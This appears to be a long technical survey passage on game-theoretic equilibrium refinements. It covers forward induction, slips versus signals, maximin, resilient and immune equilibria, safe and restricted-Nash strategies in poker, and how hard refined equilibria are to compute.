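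The lottery earns Player 1 an average of 2.25 if Player 2 goes to the opera and 1.5 if Player 2 goes to the football. Going to the football earns Player 1 0 and 1 respectively, so the lottery strictly dominates it once Player 1 has entered. Player 2 should therefore go to the opera, and Player 1 can earn 3 by entering and going there too. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game. If the original game must have the same solution, that solution does not include staying out.

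Hillas and Kohlberg conjectured that, in general, an outcome satisfies forward induction if it remains a sequential equilibrium outcome in every game tree that differs from the original only by redundant strategies. Govindan and Wilson proved this in 2009 for two-player games with generic payoffs, meaning all but a negligible set. Another version of *On Forward Induction* uses quasi-perfect equilibrium (QPE) in place of sequential equilibrium to prove the conjecture for two-player games with perfect recall.

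Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, extend the programme to any number of players. A solution, for them, is a closed and connected set of Nash equilibria, and they impose three axioms on any rule for choosing solutions:

- Every solution contains a QPE of the game tree.
- Solutions stay the same if we add dominated strategies that are strategically irrelevant, which roughly means that the other players can treat each new strategy as a mixture of old ones.
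- Solutions stay the same if we add outsiders whose choices do not affect how the original players evaluate their own strategies.

For generic game trees, every rule that satisfies these axioms selects only outcomes that are stable in Mertens's sense. The theorem thus links treating deviations as slips with treating them as signals, two approaches that seemed to conflict. Quasi-perfection assumes slips, but together with the requirement that the solution ignore irrelevant additions, it implies stability and therefore the conclusions of forward induction.

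Govindan and Wilson would have preferred to use sequential equilibrium in the first axiom, but their proof requires quasi-perfect equilibrium (QPE). Extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE) would not work, because every EFPE of Mertens's voting game contains a weakly dominated strategy, and stable sets exclude such strategies.

The same reasoning applies when a deviation reveals a player's type rather than the player's plans. Govindan and Wilson illustrate their axioms with the Beer–Quiche game, in which the first player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. The second player sees only the breakfast and wants to fight a weak opponent but not a strong one. In the usual version, the strong type prefers beer, the weak type prefers quiche, the preferred breakfast is worth 1, and avoiding a fight is worth 2. In one equilibrium, both types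 eat quiche because beer would provoke a fight. The weak type then earns 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, while the strong type earns 2 and could get 3 from beer. Beer should therefore suggest a strong player, so the second player has no reason to fight after seeing it. The strong type would then switch to beer, which breaks the equilibrium.

The argument depends mostly on invariance. Hillas and Kohlberg think invariance should be uncontroversial when the question is which behaviour is self-enforcing, but they make no such claim about the strategies people will actually play. Invariance also has a drawback. They describe a game of perfect information, due to Mertens, with a unique subgame perfect equilibrium. Adding redundant mixtures to it produces a game with a different backward-induction outcome, so the stable set has to include much more than the original equilibrium.

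### How much does an unexpected move reveal?

By entering, Player 1 shows that they hope to get more than 2. In the Battle of the Sexes, only one plan could give them more than 2, but in other games several plans could. Van Damme proposed in 1989 that if a player gives up an outside option to play a game in which exactly one equilibrium is worth more to them than the option, the other players should expect that equilibrium. He gave the following example, in which Player 1 receives 2 by staying out.

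| Player 1 enters and plays | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

After entry, (U, L) is the only equilibrium that gives Player 1 more than 2. The others use mixed strategies and give 1.5. Yet staying out remains strategically stable, and Hillas and Kohlberg defend it. If Player 1 expects L with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3, D earns 2, the same as staying out, and U earns only 1. So if Player 1 enters, Player 2 could reasonably suspect D. Player 1 might hope to earn 3 from either U or D, depending on what Player 1 expects Player 2 to do, and entering does not reveal that expectation.

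Laboratory evidence gives forward induction modest support at best. *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper et al., 1993) tested a game like the one above and found "only limited support" for the theory, although the outside option did change how people played. Cooper and colleagues point out that offering the option to one player also breaks the symmetry between the two. This can make that player's favourite outcome a natural one to coordinate on, even if the other player infers nothing from the decision to enter.

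Nagel and a co-author studied a game in which strategic stability conflicts with a theory by Harsanyi and Selten that gives every error the same small probability. The Harsanyi-Selten theory fit their data much better than strategic stability did. Several models of fairness, calibrated on other experiments, also predicted that forward induction would play no role in this game. People may therefore fail to interpret a machine's unexpected moves as deliberate signals.

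### Slips that look like plans

Treating an accidental move as a signal can hurt both players. Suppose Player 1 enters by accident and goes to the football, expecting Player 2 there. If Player 2 takes the entry as a signal and goes to the opera, both get 0, instead of 1 for Player 1 and 3 for Player 2.

Player 1 could recover from the slip by going to the opera. Player 2's prediction would then be right, even though it rested on the false premise that the slip was deliberate. To do this, Player 1 must notice the slip and guess how Player 2 will interpret it. A program that follows a precomputed plan to go to the football would do neither.

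### Plans that look like slips

Treating every deviation as a mistake creates the opposite danger. In the next game, Player 1 can end the game by playing A or continue by playing B or C. If Player 1 continues, Player 2 chooses X or Y without knowing whether Player 1 played B or C.

| Player 1's action | Player 2 replies X | Player 2 replies Y |
|---|---|---|
| A (the game ends) | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| B | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
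| C | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

Player 1 never has a reason to play B, since A earns 3 and B earns 2. Under forward induction, Player 2 therefore assumes C and replies X. But C earns nothing against X, so a Player 1 who expects this reply would not play C either. This removes Player 2's reason for assuming C, unlike in the outside-option game, where Player 2's inference makes entering profitable and so supports the inference.

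Player 2 might conclude that any move other than A was a slip. If slips to B and C are equally common, Y earns Player 2 an average of 1 and X earns 1/2, so Player 2 should reply with Y. Player 1 can then earn 6 by playing C on purpose and letting Player 2 think it was a mistake. Once Player 1 does this regularly, X becomes the better reply again.

The game does have equilibria. Suppose Player 1 slips to B and to C with probability ε each. Player 2 is indifferent between X and Y when C is exactly twice as likely as B, so in equilibrium Player 1 deliberately plays C with additional probability ε. Player 2 replies X and Y half the time each, which makes C worth 3 to Player 1, the same as A. Two-thirds of Player 1's deviations are therefore slips, and the other third are deliberate moves disguised as slips. These proportions stay the same as ε goes to zero, even though Player 1's strategy converges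 to always playing A.

Player 2 can therefore forgive a deviation, by replying Y to C, at most half the time, because a higher rate would make C better than A for Player 1. The more Player 1 could gain by pretending, the lower this limit is. If C followed by Y gave Player 1 a payoff of 60 instead of 6, Player 2 could reply Y at most one time in twenty.

Strategic stability settles that Player 1 plays A, but it doesn't settle Player 2's reply. If honest slips to C are more than twice as common as slips to B, Player 2 should always reply X. If they are less common than that, Player 2 should mix equally. (Proper equilibrium gives a third answer, with Y one third of the time, because B and C must then be equally costly mistakes.)

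In a two-player zero-sum game, a player cannot gain by faking mistakes against an equilibrium strategy, because the strategy's guaranteed payoff holds whether the opponent deviates deliberately or by accident. A player who abandons that strategy to exploit apparent mistakes loses the guarantee and becomes vulnerable to faked ones.

### Using error rates to choose a reading

In the outside-option game, Player 2 should go to the opera if the probability of meeting Player 1 there is above 3/4, since meeting at the football is worth three times as much to Player 2. Suppose Player 1 always goes to the opera after entering deliberately, but goes to each place half the time after entering by accident. The probability of the opera then exceeds 3/4 when more than half of all entries are deliberate. Player 2 should therefore read entry as a signal if it happens more than twice as often as it would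 through slips alone. If Player 1 always goes to the football after a slip, the threshold rises to four times the slip rate.

Player 2 could estimate the slip rate from games in which Player 1 cannot gain by entering, for example because staying out is worth 4. Suppose Player 1 enters one per cent of the time in those games and five per cent of the time when staying out is worth 2. About four fifths of the entries in the second case are then deliberate, so the probability that Player 1 goes to the opera is 90 per cent. If Player 1 enters only 1.5 per cent of the time in the second case, that probability is about 67 per cent and Player 2 should go to the football. This comparison assumes that Player 1 slips equally often in both games, which may be false if a slip lowers Player 1's payoff much more in one of them, as quantal response equilibrium predicts.

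Repeated deviations are stronger evidence of intent than a single one. In the chain-store game, suppose a rival initially thinks there is one chance in a million that the chain fights on purpose in every town, and that otherwise it fights only by mistake, one per cent of the time. After one fight, a mistake is still much more likely than a deliberate policy. After three fights the two are equally likely, and after four the probability that the policy is deliberate is 99 per cent. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but a lasting fault in the chain's decision-making would produce the same series of fights.

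Error rates measured under one policy may not hold under another. If Player 2 always replies X in the game with A, B and C, Player 1 has no reason to pretend, and the record will contain only honest slips. If B and C appear equally often in that record, Y looks like the better reply. But once Player 2 switches to Y, Player 1 has a reason to play C. Player 2 can check for this if it learns after each game which action Player 1 took. Nobody plays B on purpose, so a rise in C relative to B suggests that some of the apparent slips are deliberate.

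## Deviations as faults or attacks: worst-case guarantees

Players can plan for deviations without deciding whether each one is a slip or a signal. Computer scientists have long designed networks this way. They assume that a limited number of machines may break down or fall under an attacker's control and then do anything.

### Maximin and the price of caution

A maximin strategy has the best worst-case payoff. For player i, it maximises the minimum of uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ), where σ₋ᵢ ranges over everything the other players could do. In a two-player zero-sum game, a maximin strategy is also an equilibrium strategy. In other games, a maximin player also guards against opponents who would lower their own payoffs to lower the player's. In the game between Row and Column, Row's maximin strategy is B, which gives up a gain of 1 whenever Column plays correctly.

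*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses the game of Chicken to compare such strategies. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can swerve or drive straight. The driver's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Driver drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In one equilibrium, both drivers swerve 90 per cent of the time and each averages −0.1. But if the opponent always drives straight, a driver who follows this strategy averages −1.9. The maximin strategy is to swerve every time, which guarantees at least −1. If the opponent knows this, their best response is to drive straight every time. The cautious driver then always gets the worst case of −1, even though the opponent is only pursuing their own interests.

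### Resilience and immunity

A maximin player prepares for all the other players to turn hostile. In a large group, it may be more realistic to assume that only a few will. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proposed two conditions that assume a limited number of deviating players. Resilience means that these players cannot gain by deviating together, and immunity means that their deviations cannot harm the other players.

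An equilibrium is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can all gain by deviating together. Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium: Solution Concepts for the 21st Century* (Halpern, 2008) gives an example in which every player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the others get nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not 2-resilient, because any two players can double their payoffs by switching to 1 together.

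*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) also describes a stronger version, in which no deviation by the group can benefit any of its members. This matters if one player can control the rest of the group, for example by hijacking several nodes of a network. The paper allows the group to communicate in secret, since in some games the members can gain only by sharing what they know.

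A strategy profile σ is t-immune if deviations by up to t players never hurt the rest. Formally, for every set T of at most t players, every joint strategy τ that they might use, and every player i outside T,

uᵢ(τ for players in T, σ for everyone else) ≥ uᵢ(σ).

Immunity does not depend on why the players in T deviate, so it covers players with unknown motives as well as broken machines and attackers. Halpern mentions the file-sharing network Gnutella, where users gained nothing by sharing files and took on legal risk. Almost 70 per cent of users shared no files, while one per cent of the sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Those hosts may have been rational if they enjoyed sharing, but a model of self-interested users would not have predicted their behaviour.

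In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium is 1-immune, since a player who deviates cannot hurt the other. In other games, an equilibrium can be very resilient without being immune. Halpern illustrates this with n agents at a bargaining table. If all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0.

Everyone staying is k-resilient for every k, because 2 is the highest payoff in the game. It is also a strict equilibrium, since an agent who leaves alone gets 1 instead of 2, so it passes every test based on vanishing trembles. But it is not even 1-immune, because if a single agent crashes or leaves, each of the others gets nothing.

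In larger groups, a smaller error rate is enough to make staying no longer worthwhile. If each of n agents leaves by mistake with probability ε, independently of the others, an agent who stays gets 2(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ on average, while an agent who leaves gets 1 for certain. With one other agent, staying is better as long as ε is below 50 per cent. With ten others the limit is 6.7 per cent, and with a hundred it is 0.7 per cent.

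Everyone leaving is also an equilibrium, because an agent who stays behind gets 0. An agent who leaves gets 1 whatever the others do, so this equilibrium is t-immune for every t. Maximin also prescribes leaving. In this game, the immune equilibrium therefore gives every agent half of what they could have had.

### When immune equilibria exist

A (k, t)-robust equilibrium is t-immune and remains k-resilient whatever up to t other players do, even if they help the group that hopes to gain. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, which is (1, 0)-robust, but Halpern notes that stronger forms of robustness may be impossible. In the game between Row and Column, for example, the only equilibrium is (A, L), which is not immune because Column can hurt Row by playing R.

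*Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) relaxes immunity by letting the other players lose up to a fixed amount r. Everyone staying at the bargaining table satisfies this condition for r = 2. But each agent there has only 2 to lose, so the condition protects nobody at that value of r.

Robust equilibria are easier to achieve if the players have a mediator, a trusted party who collects messages and sends out instructions. The classic example is Byzantine agreement. A general wants the army either to attack or to retreat, but up to t members of the army, possibly including the general, are traitors. All loyal soldiers must make the same decision, and if the general is loyal, they must do what the general wants. A mediator makes this easy, because the general can tell the mediator, who tells everyone else. Without a mediator, a treacherous general can tell half the army to attack and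 the other half to retreat.

Abraham and colleagues work out how many players are needed to replace a mediator with ordinary messages. Sometimes the players also need a punishment strategy, which leaves everyone worse off than in equilibrium even if k + t players don't follow it. The last column gives the smallest group that can tolerate one self-interested deviator (k = 1) and one arbitrary deviator (t = 1).

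| What the players can use | Number of players | If k = t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | more than 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Private messages, known payoffs and a punishment strategy | more than 2k + 3t | 6 |
| Broadcasts to the whole group | more than 2k + 2t | 5 |
| Cryptography | more than k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | more than k + t | 3 |

In the last three rows the replacement is only approximate, so players may still gain a little by deviating. All these figures assume that messages arrive in regular rounds. Geffner and Halpern (2021) prove in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that if messages can be delayed without limit, the group needs more than 4(k + t) players, or at least nine in the example.

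In small groups, players can use a public-key infrastructure to verify who sent a message, but Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the players then have to trust this infrastructure instead of the mediator. The limit t also applies to the number of faulty players rather than the number of faults. If all seven players run the same software, a single bug could make all seven faulty, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

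### Safe equilibrium

Immunity limits how many players behave arbitrarily. Ganzfried's safe equilibrium instead limits how likely an opponent is to do so. In the simplest version, player 1 makes no mistakes and chooses a best response to

σ₂ = (1 − ε)ρ + ετ.

Here ρ is a best response by player 2 to player 1's strategy, and τ is the strategy that hurts player 1 most. Player 2 is rational with probability 1 − ε and may do anything otherwise, so player 1 prepares for the worst case. This is a Nash equilibrium when ε = 0, and player 1's strategy is maximin when ε = 1.

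Ganzfried's ε stays fixed, unlike Selten's. Ganzfried suggests choosing higher values where lives are at stake, as in driving or national security. An opponent who seems irrational may be sensible but see the payoffs differently, or may have computed a different equilibrium.

In Chicken, the arbitrary opponent always drives straight, because that is worse for the driver whether or not the driver swerves. The table shows how often the driver should swerve under each concept, using the Nash equilibrium in which both drivers randomise.

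| Chance ε that the opponent is arbitrary | Nash equilibrium | Safe equilibrium | Maximin | Driver's average payoff in safe equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 100% | −0.1 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 90% | 100% | 100% | −1 |

When ε is below 0.1, the driver can keep to the Nash strategy because the rational opponent swerves more often to offset the arbitrary one. At ε = 0.05, the rational opponent swerves about 95 per cent of the time instead of 90, keeping the overall rate at 90 per cent. Above 0.1, the overall rate would be below 90 per cent even if the rational opponent always swerved, so driving straight is too dangerous. The driver then always swerves, and the rational opponent exploits this by driving straight. Just above the threshold, most of the driver's loss therefore comes from the rational opponent.

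Below the threshold, the game also has safe equilibria in which the driver always swerves or never does. Like Nash equilibrium, safe equilibrium does not determine which equilibrium to expect.

In other games, playing cautiously does not lower a player's payoff. In Ganzfried's second example, a defender guards one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The payoffs are not zero-sum, because the two sides value the targets differently.

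| Chance ε that the attacker is arbitrary | How often the defender guards each target | Defender's worst-case average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.314 (Nash) | 31%, 47%, 22% | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 44%, 37%, 19% | −1.77 |
| 0.569 to 1 (maximin) | 61%, 1%, 37% | −0.96 |

The defender averages −0.96 in all three safe equilibria because each target's overall probability of attack, counting both rational and arbitrary attackers, is the same in each equilibrium. The maximin strategy guarantees this amount against any attacker, but the Nash strategy earns it only if the attacker behaves as expected. A defender who is unsure about the attacker therefore has good reason to play maximin even when ε is small.

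Ganzfried proves that every finite game has a safe equilibrium for every ε. For two players, the proof splits each player into one who maximises their own payoff and one who minimises the other side's. The resulting four-player game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem.

Finding a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any fixed ε below 1, so it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast method. We can show this by taking any game and adding a move that gives both players less than every original outcome. The arbitrary player always makes this move and the rational player never does. Against this move, all of the other player's original moves give the same payoff, so it does not affect which of them that player chooses. The rational players must therefore be playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

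Small games are still manageable. On a laptop, Ganzfried's exact algorithm took an average of four seconds for two players with 25 strategies each. With three players and five strategies each, it took almost eight minutes.

### Responding to a model of the opponent

A player who has watched an opponent for some time need not assume the worst about every mistake. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed the restricted Nash response in 2007 for players who have a model of the opponent but do not fully trust it. In the definition that Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, give, the opponent follows a fixed strategy σ_fix with probability p and is otherwise rational. Player 1's strategy must be a best response to

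pσ_fix + (1 − p)σ₂,

while σ₂ must be a best response to player 1's strategy. At p = 0, player 1 plays an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1, player 1 trusts the model completely.

Suppose that in matching pennies the model predicts heads 60 per cent of the time. If p is below 5/6, the rational opponent can offset this bias by showing tails more often, and player 1 does best to show each side half the time. If p is above 5/6, the rational opponent appears too rarely to offset the bias, and player 1 should always show heads, risking a dollar per round to win an average of 20 cents.

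In poker the trade-off is usually more favourable. According to *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), Johanson and colleagues found that restricted responses with carefully chosen values of p, typically 0.95 or 0.99, earned almost as much as a full best response and were much less exploitable. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* reports that in Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker used in research, a restricted response with p = 0.5 against an opponent who called too often earned 46 per cent of the best response's gain with six per cent of its exploitability.

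A simpler approach is to play the best response some of the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise, as *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) illustrates for matching pennies. In larger games, this mixture can be far riskier than a restricted response. A best response to an opponent who is close to equilibrium can be an extreme strategy, and playing it half the time keeps half of its exploitability. In the Leduc experiments, such a mixture could lose up to 2.04 chips per hand, while a restricted response with the same model and p could lose at most 0.15.

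The definition works best in zero-sum games, where a rational opponent is also the worst possible one. In general-sum games these are different opponents, and a player may want to prepare for both. Damer and Gini therefore use two parameters, one for how much the player trusts the prediction and one for how much the player is willing to lose in the worst case.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

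A strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. A player willing to lose up to ε can search for the most profitable ε-safe strategy. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies this limit to every strategy a program uses, including those it uses only to learn about its opponent. The program might still lose ε in every round if the opponent is better than expected.

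Ganzfried and Sandholm found a way to avoid this long-run loss in repeated zero-sum games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) reports that earlier research had conjectured that this was impossible. In their method, the player keeps a running total of what the opponent's mistakes have already given away and risks at most that amount.

Suppose that in matching pennies Player 2 can also forfeit, which gives Player 1 a dollar. The value of the game is still 0, since Player 2 never needs to forfeit. Player 1 starts with nothing to risk, so it shows each side half the time. If Player 2 forfeits once, Player 1 can risk that one-dollar gift to exploit Player 2's other habits. Showing heads 60 per cent of the time, for example, risks 20 cents per round. If Player 2 then shows tails five times in a row, the gift is used up and Player 1 returns to the equilibrium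 strategy. On average, Player 1 still gets at least the value of the game.

Player 1 must not count lucky wins as gifts. Suppose Player 1 shows heads or tails with equal probability in the first round and, after winning a dollar, risks it by always showing heads in the second. An opponent who knows this rule shows tails and wins the dollar back. If Player 1 loses the first round instead, nothing makes up for the loss, so Player 1 loses an average of 50 cents over the two rounds. Player 1 must therefore count only what each strategy earns on average against the opponent's actual choice.

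This guarantee also limits what Player 1 can gain. Without the option to forfeit, the half-and-half strategy earns exactly 0 on average whatever Player 2 does, so Player 1 gains nothing from Player 2's mistakes while playing it. Even after seeing Player 2 show heads a thousand times, Player 1 could not exploit the pattern without giving up the guarantee.

### Opponents who slip and opponents who attack

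Critics of worst-case play object that it wastes opportunities when opponents merely make mistakes. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls even equilibrium strategies in zero-sum games overly conservative against opponents of limited rationality. The loss can be greater in general-sum games. If Column makes a mistake only once in a thousand rounds, Row gives up an average of 0.9 per round by playing B.

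*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* tested a program against 24 flawed opponents in Leduc hold'em, allowing it to risk at most 0.15 chips per hand. Before using a new strategy, the program calculated how much a perfect opponent could win against it. Relative to an equilibrium strategy, the program won an average of 0.21 chips per hand, while a player who knew the opponents' strategies could have won 1.17.

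The program fell short partly because of the limit on losses and partly because it had to confirm each weakness before exploiting it. Confirming that the frequency of an action has changed from 10 to 28 per cent can take around a thousand observations. Of 12 opponents whose small mistakes were spread over many decisions, the program had begun to exploit only one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000.

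Defenders of worst-case play reply that an opponent may be faking a weakness. The same researchers tested this with an opponent who played badly at first, then switched to a best response once the program had adapted to exploit the apparent weakness. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with its limit in place and 1.25 without it. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shares the concern about deceptive opponents but considers the usual standard of safety too strict. In large games, even programs that are not designed to exploit opponents are somewhat exploitable, because they can compute only approximate equilibria.

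An attacker can also choose where a player's own errors occur. Suppose a program faces a thousand kinds of position, gains 1 in 999 of them, and loses 100 in the other. If positions come up at random, the program errs 0.1 per cent of the time and gains an average of 0.9. These figures apply only to random positions, and an opponent who can steer the game into the bad position makes the program lose 100 every time. Attackers have exploited strong Go programs in much the same way.

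Whether the program should play at all then depends on what share of its opponents are attackers. If it could decline and get 0, it should do so once more than about 0.9 per cent of its opponents know how to reach the bad position. It may not be able to estimate this share from past games, because the number of attackers can grow quickly once one of them has shown that the attack works.

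## Can refined strategies be computed for large games?

A refined equilibrium protects a deployed system only if someone can compute it. In a two-player zero-sum game, an ordinary equilibrium can be found by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Refinements add a small error rate ε to this program and take the limit of the solution as ε shrinks to zero. How hard that limit is to compute depends largely on where ε appears in the linear program.

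### From a game tree to a linear program

As a game grows, the list of complete plans a player could follow soon becomes too long to use. A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has 2²⁰ plans, or more than a million. Etessami credits Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel with the algorithms of the 1990s that avoid listing them by using the sequence form, which describes a strategy by the player's own sequences of moves. Each information set adds only as many sequences as it has actions, so the same player has 40 sequences, plus the empty one.

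A strategy gives each sequence q a weight x(q), the product of the player's probabilities for the actions in it. The empty sequence has weight 1. At each information set that q leads to, the weights of the sequences that extend q by one action must add up to x(q). If y holds the opponent's weights, the expected payoff is the sum of x(q)U(q, q′)y(q′) over all pairs of sequences. U(q, q′) is the sum of the payoffs at the end points that the pair leads to, each multiplied by the probability of the chance moves on the way. The expected payoff is linear in x when y is fixed, and linear in y when x is fixed. If it were written with a separate probability for each action, it would contain products of a player's own probabilities.

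The first game between Black and White gives a very small linear program. White chooses weights x(l) and x(r) that are non-negative and add up to 1. A further variable v stands for the payoff White can guarantee. White maximises v subject to

v ≤ −1 (if Black plays a) and v ≤ 5x(r) (if Black plays b).

The best value is −1, and White achieves it with any mixture of l and r, so a solver may return l, the reply that fails to exploit Black's mistake. Longer games have one such variable for each of the opponent's information sets, and each variable's limit includes the variables for the opponent's later decisions.

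### Where the trembles go

Now suppose that Black must play a and b with probability at least ε each and can distribute the remaining 1 − 2ε freely. White then maximises

−ε + 5εx(r) + (1 − 2ε)v

under the same constraints as before. The only solution is x(r) = 1. This is the program for a one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium (QPE), in which only the opponent slips, and ε appears in the objective alone.

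In an ordinary QPE, White slips too, so the program also needs the constraints x(l) ≥ ε and x(r) ≥ ε, where ε is a constant on the right-hand side. In an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE) of the game with Out and In, the weight of "In, then B" must be at least ε x(In) instead of the constant ε². This puts ε in the constraint matrix, because it multiplies an unknown.

| Refinement | Who slips | Where ε appears |
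|---|---|---|
| One-sided QPE | The opponent | Objective |
| QPE | Both players | Objective and right-hand side |
| EFPE | Both players | Constraint matrix |

Farina and Sandholm explain why the programs become harder to solve further down this table. The standard method, the simplex method, moves from corner to corner of the set of allowed solutions. It identifies each corner by a basis, a list of the variables that may be nonzero there. Setting all other variables to zero leaves a system of equations that determines the corner. The solver has to factorise this system's matrix after every move.

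If ε is in the matrix, the matrix mixes entries of ordinary size with entries of a millionth or less, and rounding errors can make the system unsolvable. If ε is on the right-hand side, the matrix doesn't cause this problem, but the allowed set changes with ε, so a corner that exists at one error rate may be ruled out at a smaller one. If ε is only in the objective, the allowed set stays the same and only the ranking of its corners can change.

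### Why not choose a very small ε?

Farina and Gatti (2016), in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, prove that for EFPE there is always an ε small enough that any basis optimal at that ε is also optimal at every smaller one. Their proof extends an argument that Miltersen and Sørensen had used for QPE. Whether a basis is optimal depends on the signs of certain ratios of polynomials in ε. If the coefficients are whole numbers no larger than μ, none of these signs can change between 0 and 1/(2μ), because the lowest power of ε outweighs all the others there. An ε of 1/(2μ) is therefore small enough.

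Farina and Gatti also give a formula for a safe value of ε. The number of digits needed to write this value grows only polynomially with the size of the game, which is enough for a theoretical result. But for a system of 100 equations, the formula gives an ε below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. In *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria*, Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2022) consider methods that depend on such values to be highly impractical.

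### Testing whether a solution is stable

Farina, Gatti and Sandholm published a more practical algorithm in 2018. It starts with a moderately small ε and checks afterwards whether it was small enough:

1. Choose a value for ε, such as 10⁻⁶.
2. Solve the linear program at that value and record the optimal basis.
3. Test whether this basis would remain optimal as ε goes to zero.
4. If so, compute the limit of the solution and stop. Otherwise reduce ε and return to step 2.

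To pass the test, the basis must keep giving a feasible solution, and bringing in an excluded variable must never improve the objective. Both conditions depend on the sign of an expression in ε when ε is close to zero, and the term with the lowest power of ε determines that sign.

For example, suppose White must reply without knowing whether Black has slipped once, which has probability ε, or twice, which has probability ε². Reply R earns 1 more than L after one slip, but 10,000 less after two. The advantage of R is therefore ε − 10,000ε². At ε = 0.001 this is −0.009, so the solver chooses L. But the lowest-order term is positive, so the advantage becomes positive as ε shrinks, and L fails the test. Once ε is divided by 1,000, the solver chooses R, which passes.

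The loop must end, because every optimal basis is stable once ε falls below the theoretical threshold. Starting from 10⁻⁶ and dividing by 1,000 each time, the algorithm would need at most 32 reductions to get below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but a solution can pass the stability check long before then.

In one-sided QPE the allowed set never changes, so the solver can start each round from the corner it found in the previous one and skip the first part of the test. The second part involves only polynomials, as it does for ordinary QPE. For EFPE it involves ratios of polynomials, and the matrix may have no inverse at ε = 0, so the test needs more complicated algebra.

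### How long it takes

Farina and Sandholm timed all three refinements in 2021. Their program first solved each game with a commercial solver at ε = 10⁻⁶. If the basis was unstable, it switched to a solver that they had modified to calculate with 1,000 digits. The stability test itself used exact fractions, so the final strategies contain no rounding error. These are the times for the first player's strategy, on a single processor core:

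| Game | End points in the tree | One-sided QPE | QPE | EFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 13,824 | 5.5 s | 26 s | 56 s |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 98,956 | 8.4 s | 43 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Liar's dice | 147,420 | 27 s | 2 min 18 s | 11 min 2 s |
| Poker endgame | 21.6 million | 19 min 36 s | failed | failed |

The one-sided version was four to five times as fast as ordinary QPE in these games, but only about twice as fast for the second player in Leduc poker. EFPE usually took about twice as long as QPE, but about five times as long in Liar's dice.

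The endgame comes from the match in which the program Libratus beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em. It covers only the last round of betting in one hand, with fewer bet sizes than Libratus considered. Even in this reduced game, only one-sided QPE produced strategies for both players. Ordinary QPE produced a strategy only for the second player, in just under 12 minutes, and EFPE produced none. Numerical instability caused these failures, so a faster computer would not have prevented them.

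Farina and Sandholm could compute a refined strategy for the endgame only because they used a technique that reduced the non-zero entries in the payoff matrix from 21 million to about 167,000. They regarded a game of this size as the limit of what refinement methods could handle in 2021. Computing a refined strategy still took 10 to 100 times as long as computing an ordinary equilibrium with commercial software.

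### How hard is the problem in theory?

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's size. Here, the input is the whole game tree. The table lists the main results for refinements, and the complexity classes that several of them use are explained below.

| Game | Problem | Difficulty |
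|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum | Find an EFPE, a QPE, a one-sided QPE or a proper equilibrium of either kind | Polynomial time |
| Two players, general-sum | Find an EFPE or a QPE | PPAD-complete |
| Three or more players | Find strategies close to an exact EFPE or QPE | FIXPₐ-complete |
| Three or more players | Find strategies that almost satisfy the conditions | PPAD-complete |
| Three players, normal form | Check whether a given equilibrium is perfect | NP-hard |
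| Potential games | Find a perfect or proper equilibrium without randomisation | PLS-complete |

In 2026, Ganzfried proved that extensive-form proper equilibrium, which ranks the mistakes at each information set by how much they reduce the player's payoff, belongs in the first row. The obstacle was the number of possible rankings, which exceeds 3.6 million for ten actions. His program represents all these rankings with a ten-by-ten grid of variables whose rows and columns must have equal sums. It then looks for a basis that remains valid as ε approaches zero.

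Ganzfried determines what to do at information sets that nobody reaches in the limit by comparing the leading terms of the vanishing weights. In the game with Out and In, the weights of "In" and of "In, then G" both go to zero, but their ratio goes to 1, so the player should choose G. He does not claim that the method is efficient in practice. He credits ChatGPT with a substantial role in developing the theorem and its proof.

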